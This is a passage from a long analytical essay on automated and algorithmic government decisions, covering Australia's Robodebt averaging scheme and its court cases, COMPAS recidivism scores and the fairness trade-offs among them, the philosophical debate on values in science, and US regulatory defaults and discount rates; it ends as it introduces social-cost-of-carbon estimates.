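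Before Robodebt, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, officers averaged income in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result reflected what they had really earned. A mismatch with the tax data started an inquiry, in which an officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the mismatch could lead to a debt without any of those steps. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain large overpayments. From September 2016, the automated system sent out 20,000 notices a week.

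The old practice and the new one used the same division, but in the old one a person had usually established first that an average would be fair. The defence left out this check, which had made the old practice acceptable. Even a long history wouldn't have made averaging lawful, because the statute had required fortnightly figures all along.

Officials knew about this problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A document that the minister signed in February 2015 noted that the plan would need a change in the law. The paper that went to a Cabinet committee a month later didn't mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee's ministers approved the savings without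 being told that averaging would produce them.

### Four years of failed checks

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion supporting averaging "as a last resort", and falsely said that the 2014 warning concerned an earlier version of the plan. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". This was true in the narrow sense that the program calculated correctly from the information it had. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

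Tribunal members who looked at individual debts had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The department corrected those people's debts but didn't appeal the decisions or change the system. It benefited because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions.

Deanna Amato's case finally forced a change. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that the department claimed A$2,754 from her for study support she had received in 2012. It sent letters to an old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and took her tax refund before she knew of any debt. In September 2019, while her case was under way, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On November 27, the government agreed to court orders declaring that its demand was not valid.

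Because the government conceded, no judge had to rule on a contested argument about averaging. The declarations in the later class action, *Prygodicz*, still identify the error quite precisely. They cover decisions that relied solely on averaged tax data, where the government had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. An official who has payslips showing the same wage every fortnight may still divide by 26, but the government could not use an average without considering whether the person's wage was steady.

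### Refunds, findings and a second settlement

The government promised to refund about A$751 million it had recovered from about 381,000 people, and it cancelled the remaining averaged debts. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement that added A$112 million, including legal costs, mostly to compensate people for the time the government had held their money. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing from the settlement. Their debts were based largely on payslips, bank statements and other records, and Murphy thought their claims were weak. When someone checked the discrepancies found by the tax comparison, some were evidently real overpayments.

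Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Later inquiries found more deceit than he had. The Royal Commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and described a sustained effort to conceal its legal problems. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared the other four. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because they thought there was too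 little admissible evidence to prove a crime.

In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, the largest from a class action in Australia, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). By then Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well over the A$1.7 billion it had expected to save with the whole package of welfare measures. About 125,000 people were due to share the new compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament settled in advance this time whether the compensation would count as income that could reduce their benefits. It passed a bill in September exempting the payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

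### When a computer's letter is not a decision

People can usually challenge an official decision, but an Australian court has cast doubt on whether everything a government computer sends out counts as a decision. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that the officer didn't read before it went out. The letter contained an offer to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

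In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally read as saying the payment would settle everything, but two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so the tax office had no decision to go back on. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

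Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the letter would look like a decision to an outsider, given how the agency normally worked. Otherwise officials could disown a letter by citing what they had been thinking. He also warned that departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk, involving humans only if somebody asked for a review. He doubted that such mix-ups would be rare, as the majority expected.

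Applied literally, the majority's test in *Pintarich* could mean that a Robodebt notice no official had considered was not a decision. That might help a recipient who argued that no debt existed, but it could also leave them with nothing to appeal. The courts avoided this result in *Amato* and *Prygodicz*, where the agreed orders treated the debts as invalid government decisions. The *Pintarich* majority accepted that its test might not suit every kind of dispute.

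Some Australian statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, let a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. These statutes make clear who is responsible for a decision, but they don't ensure that the program has enough evidence for it. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to seek review, a body to audit the systems, and publication of their business rules and algorithms. The debt notices didn't explain how the department had reached its figures, but published rules would have exposed the averaging early.

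In 2024 Parliament took a smaller step by amending the Privacy Act. The amendment requires government agencies and many businesses to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and the kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty is due to begin on December 10, 2026. An agency could comply by disclosing that it uses tax data to calculate welfare debts, without mentioning that it averages the data or that recipients will have to disprove the debts.

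## Recidivism scores: estimating a probability and choosing a cut-off

In the Robodebt scheme, officials treated an estimate of people's income as a fact. A more careful office might have the machine estimate only a probability and leave a person to decide what to do about it. American criminal courts already work roughly this way with recidivism scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Depending on the state, officials use these scores in decisions about bail, parole and sentences. The company Northpointe makes the best-known one, COMPAS, which runs from 1 to 10.

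If the strong claim holds for anything beyond simple sums, it should hold for recidivism scores, where the calculation and the value judgment look unusually easy to separate. Whether a man will commit another crime is a question of fact, even though nobody knows the answer yet, while deciding how much risk the public should accept to avoid jailing him needlessly requires a value judgment.

### Predict first, then judge

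*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), precisely defines the split between calculation and value judgment. In its model, someone has to choose an action without knowing for certain what state the world is in. Prediction means using known information to estimate how likely each state is, and judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each state.

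Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse it. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer compared with letting a thief's payment through, which it can't learn from a better fraud detector.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can make such judgments. That assumption looked safer in 2019 than it does now, since a language model will produce a figure for the harm of a needless night in jail when asked. But the strong claim requires that the figure come from someone with the authority to set it, whether or not a machine can produce one.

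Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed much the same arrangement for scientists. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus, and a scientist must decide whether to declare the whole batch safe. A doctor who is about to inoculate children needs more confidence than a vet who is about to inoculate monkeys. A single declaration can't suit both, and the scientist may not know who will use the vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and that the doctor and the vet should each decide whether it is high enough.

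In criminal courts too, the best argument for separating the calculation from the value judgment is that different decisions need different thresholds. A 30 per cent chance of another crime might justify a place on a drug treatment programme but not detention. If the tool supplies only the probability, whoever is responsible for each decision can use the same number and set the threshold.

Another argument for using the scores is their accuracy. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018, from bail records in New York City, that releasing defendants in the order a prediction program ranked them could cut missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. This was a simulation, and judges who see a score don't have to follow it.

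### Turning costs into a cut-off

Suppose a judge must either detain a defendant until trial or release him, and *P* is the probability that he would commit a crime if released. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. Detaining someone who would not have committed a crime is a false positive, and releasing someone who goes on to commit one is a false negative. *C_FP* and *C_FN* measure how bad each mistake is.

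If the judge detains him, there is a 1 − *P* chance that this was a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − *P*) × *C_FP*. If the judge releases him, the expected cost is *P* × *C_FN*. Detention is the better choice when

*P × C_FN > (1 − P) × C_FP*,

which rearranges to

*P > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)*.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was talking about convictions, but if a judge applied his ratio to detention, the cut-off would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

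People who have estimated the harm of each mistake for risk scores have reached very different ratios. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates in which a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Those ratios put the cut-off at about 0.28 and 0.06. A man with a predicted 40 per cent chance of committing another crime would therefore go home under Blackstone's ratio, or if the two mistakes were equally bad, but would go to jail under either of the other two ratios, even though the prediction is the same in all four cases.

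This partly supports the split, because the formula is a pure calculation and gathers the value choice into a ratio that a legislature could debate and publish. But the formula is very simple. It counts no downside to detaining somebody who would have committed a crime, although jail is expensive and he may lose his job. It gives the same weight to a future shoplifting and a future shooting. It also treats detaining a man who lives alone the same as detaining the only parent of three children. Somebody could add all of these factors, but each would require another value judgment.

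COMPAS doesn't follow Jeffrey's proposal. The score is a rank within a comparison group, so an 8 means the defendant scored higher than about 70 per cent of that group, not that he has an 80 per cent chance of committing a crime. Northpointe also sorts the scores into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10), so when a judge reads "high risk", the company has already applied a cut-off. To use the formula with different costs, the judge would first need a table that converts scores into probabilities.

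### Can an estimate be free of values?

A company could fix that by printing the probability, but some philosophers think value judgments would remain. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because no evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

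Rudner foresaw the reply that a scientist could just report the probability of a hypothesis. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 40 per cent has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 40 per cent. The scientist had to decide that the evidence for that second hypothesis was strong enough, so reporting a probability doesn't avoid the value judgment. Jeffrey responded that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that this and other difficulties "may be fatal" to his own view, but he didn't think they could rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

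Rudner is right that somebody has to decide when to stop checking and release a number. But this alone doesn't show that the value judgment is large. More work that moved the estimate from 40 to 41 per cent would rarely change what a judge ought to do.

Douglas (2000) makes a stronger argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, because she looks at the choices that come before the estimate. "Inductive risk" is the risk of being wrong when accepting a claim. She argues that scientists run this risk when they choose a method and sort their data, as well as when they announce a conclusion.

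Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed rats different doses for two years, then examined the animals' livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three examinations gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists couldn't agree even with a new classification system, so they voted, and the article about their work called four votes out of seven a consensus.

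Counting every borderline slide as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous, which protects the public but may impose needless costs on industry, and counting them all as harmless does the opposite. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologist would normally help, but the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so a pathologist could recognise slides from high-dose rats under the microscope. Maine relaxed its rules partly because of the 1990 count.

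Douglas thinks values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands but never count as evidence. On her view, scientists may not call a slide harmless because they would like dioxins to be safe. She objects to Jeffrey's division of labour because the regulator who is supposed to weigh the consequences never sees the borderline slides. The probability the regulator receives already depends on somebody else's decisions about them.

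Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this reasoning to machine learning and argues that designing a recidivism tool involves trade-offs that reflect values. A developer might have to decide whether a fight at fourteen should count against a man of thirty, or whether to drop defendants whose records lack a release date. If the incomplete records come mostly from one overworked jail, dropping them means the model is trained on fewer people from that jail. A judge who sees "40 per cent" can't tell what the developer decided.

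### Betz's reply

The best defence of Jeffrey drops his requirement that scientists report a single probability. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, accepts that scientists would make value choices if they had to give plain answers to uncertain questions, but he denies that they have to. The pathologists could report all three tumour counts and work out what follows from each. Scientists can also state a result conditionally, as in "if borderline slides count as cancer, the risk is this high", or admit that they don't know.

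Douglas has argued against this strategy that even a statement of uncertainty can be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns. Nobody thinks a policy adviser must weigh the moral consequences of being wrong about that. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tells its authors to give a full probability distribution only when they know enough. When they know less, they can give a range or an order of magnitude, or say only whether something will rise or fall.

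His motive is democratic. He thinks elected bodies should choose a society's goals, and that they lose some of that power if experts build their own values into the findings. People who want to leave value judgments to humans when using AI often share this worry.

A recidivism tool built on Betz's principles might report a probability "between 28 and 52 per cent, depending on which arrests count and which county's records we use". If the judge's cut-off is 91 per cent, the judge should release the man, because the whole range falls below it. If the cut-off is 50 per cent, the range includes values on both sides, so the judge also needs a rule for acting on ranges. One such rule is to assume the worst, which Jeffrey thought was too pessimistic as a general policy. It is also unclear which end of the range is the worst, since a judge worried about victims would use 52 per cent and one worried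 about jailing people needlessly would use 28.

Betz can accept this, since he wants the judge to supply the values. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that values are inescapable when uncertainty limits how well a society can evaluate its policies. The harder problem is deciding what goes into the range. If the developer includes every defensible model, the range might run from 5 to 90 per cent, which is too wide to be useful, but leaving some out is the same sort of choice that Douglas described. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons.

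Betz grants that scientists may lack the time or resources to set out every uncertainty, but defends value-free advice as an ideal to work towards. That seems right for a climate report, which hundreds of people spend years writing. But a bail hearing may last only a few minutes, and the judge wants a number. To make that number easier to use, the developer has to make more choices on the judge's behalf. The same problem will arise for any AI system restricted to reporting probabilities.

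### Rearrest is not reoffending

The most important of these choices is the label, the recorded outcome for each past case that developers need to train or check a prediction tool. They want to predict crime, but the records show arrests rather than all the crimes that people commit.

Many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, usually by arresting someone. The data count a burglar whom the police never catch as not having reoffended, and may count a man arrested for something he didn't do as having reoffended.

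Suppose courts release 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 40 in each commit another crime. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 20 of the 40. In the other they arrest 10. A program that uses addresses will estimate a risk of 20 per cent for the first neighbourhood and 10 per cent for the second, although people in both are equally likely to commit a crime. The estimates are accurate about arrests, and checking them against later data won't expose the problem, because those data also record arrests.

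Using arrests to stand in for crimes is like using a count of job applications to stand in for reasonable effort in the benefit claim. The benefit office could at least have asked whether the effort was reasonable, but nobody can observe who really reoffends, so the developer of a recidivism score has to choose among imperfect substitutes. Counting only convictions would remove some innocent people from the data but miss more of the guilty. Counting only violent crimes would leave out many drug arrests, which depend heavily on where police look, but a tool trained that way wouldn't identify a persistent burglar as high-risk. The developer therefore decides which crimes matter and which errors are worse when choosing a label, long before a judge sees a score.

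The data also don't show what people detained by judges would have done if released. The developer has to make an assumption, usually that they would have behaved like released people with similar records. But this may be wrong, because judges may have detained them for something the records left out, such as a threat in the courtroom.

Somebody also has to decide whether the predictions are accurate enough to use. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, while the pooled guesses of online volunteers who read a short description of each defendant were right 67 per cent of the time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a similar question about a contest to predict how people's lives turn out. If researchers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may give up policies that would have helped people, but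 if they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may spend money on programs that fail the people they were meant to help. Accuracy figures don't measure how bad each mistake would be, so deciding whether the predictions are good enough takes a value judgment.

### Two fair scores that conflict

COMPAS does not use race as an input, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's data covered people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 of them and found that, among those with no recorded reoffence in the next two years, about 45 per cent of Black defendants had scored above 4, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

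Northpointe answered that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants above the cut-off, similar shares of Black and white people reoffended, according to the records. ProPublica had instead compared the share of people who scored above the cut-off among those who did not reoffend.

Chouldechova showed that both could be right, and that the two findings were connected. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who reoffend. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score flags anyway. *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of people who do reoffend but whom the score misses. Then

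*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*.

This follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend. If *FNR* is 0.3, the score correctly flags 350 of them. If *PPV* is 0.6, those 350 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so the score flags about 583 people, and 233 of them are false positives. The false positive rate is therefore 233 out of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or about 0.47.

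A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.3 and the same *PPV* and *FNR*. The score flags 350 of them, including 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 140 people who don't. Because 700 people in this group don't reoffend, the false positive rate is only 0.20. Although nobody has treated the groups differently, a person who doesn't reoffend is still more than twice as likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second.

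In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differ, no imperfect score can have the same *PPV*, *FPR* and *FNR* for both groups. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off too low and should have used 7, but the disparity remained at that cut-off, as the formula implies.

These figures are more than a decade old and come from a single county, but the algebra applies to any score. Skeem and Lowenkamp, in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, studied 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision and stress that the trade-off arises whether a human or an algorithm makes the prediction. Going back to unaided judges would leave the trade-off in place and make it harder to measure.

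So somebody has to choose. A court could require equal false positive rates and equal *PPV* for both groups, but Chouldechova calculates that the score would then miss around 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend. That could be bad for their victims, many of whom may also be Black. Or the court could give up equal *PPV* and use a different cut-off for each race, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. By the cut-off formula, though, that would mean giving the same mistake a different relative weight depending on the defendant's race, which American constitutional law makes very hard to justify.

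Jeffrey's proposal partly survives this conflict, because a developer can supply accurate probabilities and leave the cut-off to a court. But Chouldechova also cites a proof that a similar conflict arises without any cut-off. If a score of 6 is to mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups, then people who don't reoffend can't in general have the same average score in both groups, and neither can people who do. A developer who makes the probabilities accurate for each group has therefore already prioritized that kind of fairness. This is probably the right priority for an estimate, since a judge can't weigh the consequences of a decision using a number that means different things for different people, but it is harder to defend when the base rates come from arrests.

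### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without the owner's permission. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS charts that showed a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the charts when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

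Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the score because Northpointe kept its method secret, that the score was based on how groups behave instead of on him, and that it wrongly considered his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but attached conditions. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

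This boundary rule, under which the tool may inform but the judge must decide, comes close to the strong claim. But it is very hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted that. The judge may well have been right, but people aren't always good at knowing what influenced them. The sentence in one case can't show how much a judge relied on a score, just as one refused loan couldn't show how much a bank relied on SCHUFA's.

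The conditions also do little about the choices built into the score, because a judge who is warned that the method is secret still doesn't know what to be careful about. The court reasoned that taking account of sex makes the score more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. That is a good reason if accuracy is all that matters. But whether a man should be at greater risk of a longer sentence because of what other men have done is a normative question, and the developer answered it before any judge did.

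### What judges do with scores

The evidence suggests that judges often depart from the process that supporters of the split hope for, in which judges use the probabilities to correct their own guesses and then apply their values.

Virginia gave judges a simple points-based score for people convicted of certain non-violent crimes and recommended alternatives to prison for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

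Age was part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the score counted youth against them. Judges have long done the reverse, because they think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old for the same theft. They stayed lenient with young defendants whatever the score. In this respect the judges did keep a value judgment, but doing so meant setting aside one of the most useful pieces of information in the prediction. A researcher who looked only at later crimes would have counted this leniency as a forecasting error.

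That problem also affects how to read a 2023 working paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang on bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. The paper found that 90 per cent of the judges were worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct before trial when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. A judge who released a mother because her children had nobody else could look like a bad forecaster by this measure, though it seems unlikely that this explains most of the overrides.

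Experiments can show more directly whether a score changes decisions. In about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether the judge received a risk assessment. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Unlike Angelova's team, they also found that the tool alone would have been less accurate than the judge. The places, tools and methods differ, so neither result settles whether judges should follow scores in general.

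From 2011, Kentucky law not only required judges to consider a risk score but also made release without a cash payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. Stevenson found that this produced only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. Alex Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by comparing Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. It found that a recommendation to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases.

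Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame. A judge who releases a man who then hurts somebody may end up in the newspapers, while nobody hears about the man who was jailed needlessly. If a state-approved tool recommended the release, the blame doesn't fall on the judge alone. In terms of the cut-off formula, the recommendation reduced the harm a wrong release would do to the judge, but not the harm it would do to a victim.

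## Discount rates and default assumptions in US regulation

A judge who reads a recidivism score can't see the choices its developer made. US agencies that regulate chemicals have worked on a similar problem for more than forty years. Their main guide is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, which distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Assessors describe how a substance may affect people's health, and managers decide what to do about it, weighing health against cost and other factors. For a solvent used in paint factories, the assessors would estimate how many extra cancers it causes, and the head of the agency would decide whether preventing them justifies new ventilation.

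### Filling the gaps in the science

Congress asked for the study after years of argument over saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and other substances. An industry group and a bill in Congress both proposed moving risk assessment to an organisation outside the regulatory agencies. The National Academies' Red Book rejected this in its *Recommendations* chapter. The committee had found no clear evidence that separate offices kept policy out of the science, and it thought assessors and managers needed to talk to each other. For example, an assessor can't estimate how much solvent workers would still breathe in without knowing what ventilation the agency is considering.

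The committee instead wanted agencies to keep the two jobs distinct in writing. Before an agency decided whether to regulate a substance, it would publish an assessment that stated its assumptions, and independent scientists would review it. Their criticism would not bind the agency.

The committee wrote that risk assessment "cannot be made completely free of policy considerations", because someone has to fill the gaps in the evidence. Scientists can't feed suspected carcinogens to people, so they give large doses to rats and estimate what small doses would do to humans. In one study, scientists used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of dimethylnitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Two models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7. Such models can fit the high-dose results equally well, yet a regulator who used the third would allow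 about 90 times as much as one who used the first. A scientist who picks the strictest model to protect the public is making a policy choice. The committee added that even what a scientist considers expert judgment may mix evidence with personal values.

The committee proposed making such choices in advance. An agency would adopt guidelines specifying which model to use when the evidence doesn't favour one, and apply them to every chemical. Regulators now call these choices default assumptions. The National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the Red Book, describes this as a change from choosing substance by substance to choosing once.

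A default still contains a value judgment, but it makes favouritism harder. An agency with no default could spare a profitable pesticide by using a lenient model for it and a strict model for the next one. A default requires the agency to treat both the same way or explain the exception.

Agencies had already found such guidelines hard to write. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration published several hundred pages of them in 1980 so that its staff would not have to argue the same questions about every chemical. When the committee reported, the agency had not yet based any published assessment on them. A court threw out another agency's guidelines because that agency had not let the public comment on them.

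In 1983 William Ruckelshaus, who led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), set a stricter standard than the committee had. He said that risk assessment must rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", according to Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991). An agency that took him literally could not have chosen among the three nitrosamine models.

A later National Research Council committee revised the scheme in *Science and Decisions* (2009). It kept the distinction between assessment and management but wanted managers involved earlier, so that assessors would know before they began which options the agency was considering. If a factory can use either of two solvents, a rough comparison of both may help more than five years of work on one. The committee told the EPA to keep using defaults and to state what evidence would justify departing from them. It also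 drew attention to unwritten defaults, such as agencies' tendency to treat untested chemicals as though they posed no risk. No official had to defend that assumption, because it took effect when officials did nothing.

### Policy presented as science

The Red Book's approach depends on agencies being open about their policy choices. Wagner (1995) argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* that they mostly weren't. She wrote that agencies engage in a "science charade", exaggerating what science contributed to a standard so that they don't have to answer for its policy choices.

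Her main example shows why outsiders find this hard to detect. Suppose an agency wants to know what concentration of formaldehyde in drinking water would give one person in a million cancer. Somebody has to decide whether to count benign tumours in the test animals or only malignant ones, which carries the same inductive risk as reading the dioxin slides. Experiments can show how many tumours high doses cause, but somebody has to choose a model for low doses and decide how much more sensitive people may be than mice. Regulators often assume a factor of 100. Scientists can estimate how much water adults drink, but somebody has to choose among several plausible models of how much formaldehyde the body absorbs.

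Because scientific and policy questions alternate in this way, an agency can't give the first half of the job to scientists and the second half to officials. The policy questions also look scientific. In principle an experiment could show whether a low dose causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, but it would need about six million rodents. For saccharin, the estimated risk ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the model chosen.

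Wagner found that agencies' published explanations nevertheless consisted almost entirely of studies and calculations, and at most referred to policy choices as "agency judgments". In some cases officials seem to have misunderstood the problem and handed the whole job to staff scientists. But agencies also had reasons to present policy choices as science, since a standard that looks scientific is harder for the public to dispute and more likely to survive in court. By 1987 they had issued fewer than 15 per cent of the standards they needed under laws that required a scientific basis. Wagner blamed this practice for part of the delay, because experts kept debating questions that research could not settle.

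She wanted the law to require agencies to separate the science in a standard from the policy, and courts to check that they had done so accurately. That would be hard for judges, since by her own account it takes scientific training to see where the evidence stops.

Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, called her article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation, although he was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies. Agencies can also make the opposite mistake of treating a question as a policy choice after evidence has settled it. An agency that assumes by default that people react as rats do should drop the assumption if researchers show that they don't. The EPA accepted this in 1991 for certain kidney tumours, which depend on a protein that male rats produce and people do not.

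### What goes into a discount rate

A discount rate ought to be harder to hide than a choice among cancer models, because it is a single number that an agency can print on the first page. It is the parameter that converts future costs and benefits into today's money:

*present value = damage ÷ (1 + r)^t*,

where *r* is the yearly rate and *t* is the number of years. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $138 today at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and $1.15 at 7 per cent. If a regulation would cost $100 now and prevent that damage, its benefits exceed its costs at 2 per cent but not at 3 per cent. The answer changes at about 2.33 per cent.

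The discount rate is based partly on observed investment returns. If someone invests $138 at 2 per cent above inflation, it will grow to $1,000 in a century. Spending $500 today to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now would therefore look wasteful, because investing $138 would cover the damage. In 2003, the White House told agencies to use two rates based on such returns. The 3 per cent rate was roughly what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation, and the 7 per cent rate was the average pre-tax return on private investment. In 2023, it lowered the main rate to 2 per cent, largely because bonds had been paying less.

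But no observation can show that bond returns are the right basis for a discount rate. People who buy bonds are mostly choosing between spending their own money now and later, whereas regulators who discount over a century are weighing people alive today against people who haven't been born. And usually nobody makes the investment, so a family whose house floods in 2126 gains nothing from the $138 the government could have set aside for them.

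Economists often split the rate into parts with a formula named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r = ρ + η × g*.

Here *g* is how fast consumption per person will grow, which is a factual question, though very hard to answer over a century. *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who can spend twice as much, and if *η* is 2, it matters a quarter as much. Researchers can look for evidence about *η* in how people take risks or how governments tax the rich, but using it to weigh one generation against another is a value judgment. Choosing *ρ*, which reduces the weight given to people's wellbeing simply because they live later, is also a value judgment.

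Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, set *ρ* at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and *η* at 1. The American economist William Nordhaus set them at 1.5 per cent and 2. If both had expected growth of 2 per cent, Stern's values would have given a discount rate of 2.1 per cent, making the $1,000 of damage worth $125 today, and Nordhaus's would have given 5.5 per cent, making it worth less than $5.

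Nordhaus chose his parameters so that the formula would match the returns people actually earn, and he objected that Stern was imposing his own ethics on everyone else. Stern thought markets don't show what people owe to later generations. Nordhaus's method is a reasonable way to respect the preferences of people alive now, but whether those preferences should determine the discount rate is an ethical question that more data on interest rates won't settle.

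### The social cost of carbon

These choices matter most for the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that one extra ton of carbon dioxide does over the centuries it affects the climate. Agencies have used it to judge rules on cars, power plants and appliances. Analysts predict how much the ton will warm the planet, estimate the harm in each future year, and discount that harm to its present value.

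In 2010, a group of federal agencies estimated the social cost of carbon dioxide at $21 a ton, using a discount rate of 3 per cent. The table compares the group's interim 2021 estimates with the EPA's 2023 estimates. All the estimates in the table are in 2020 dollars, for a ton emitted in 2020.

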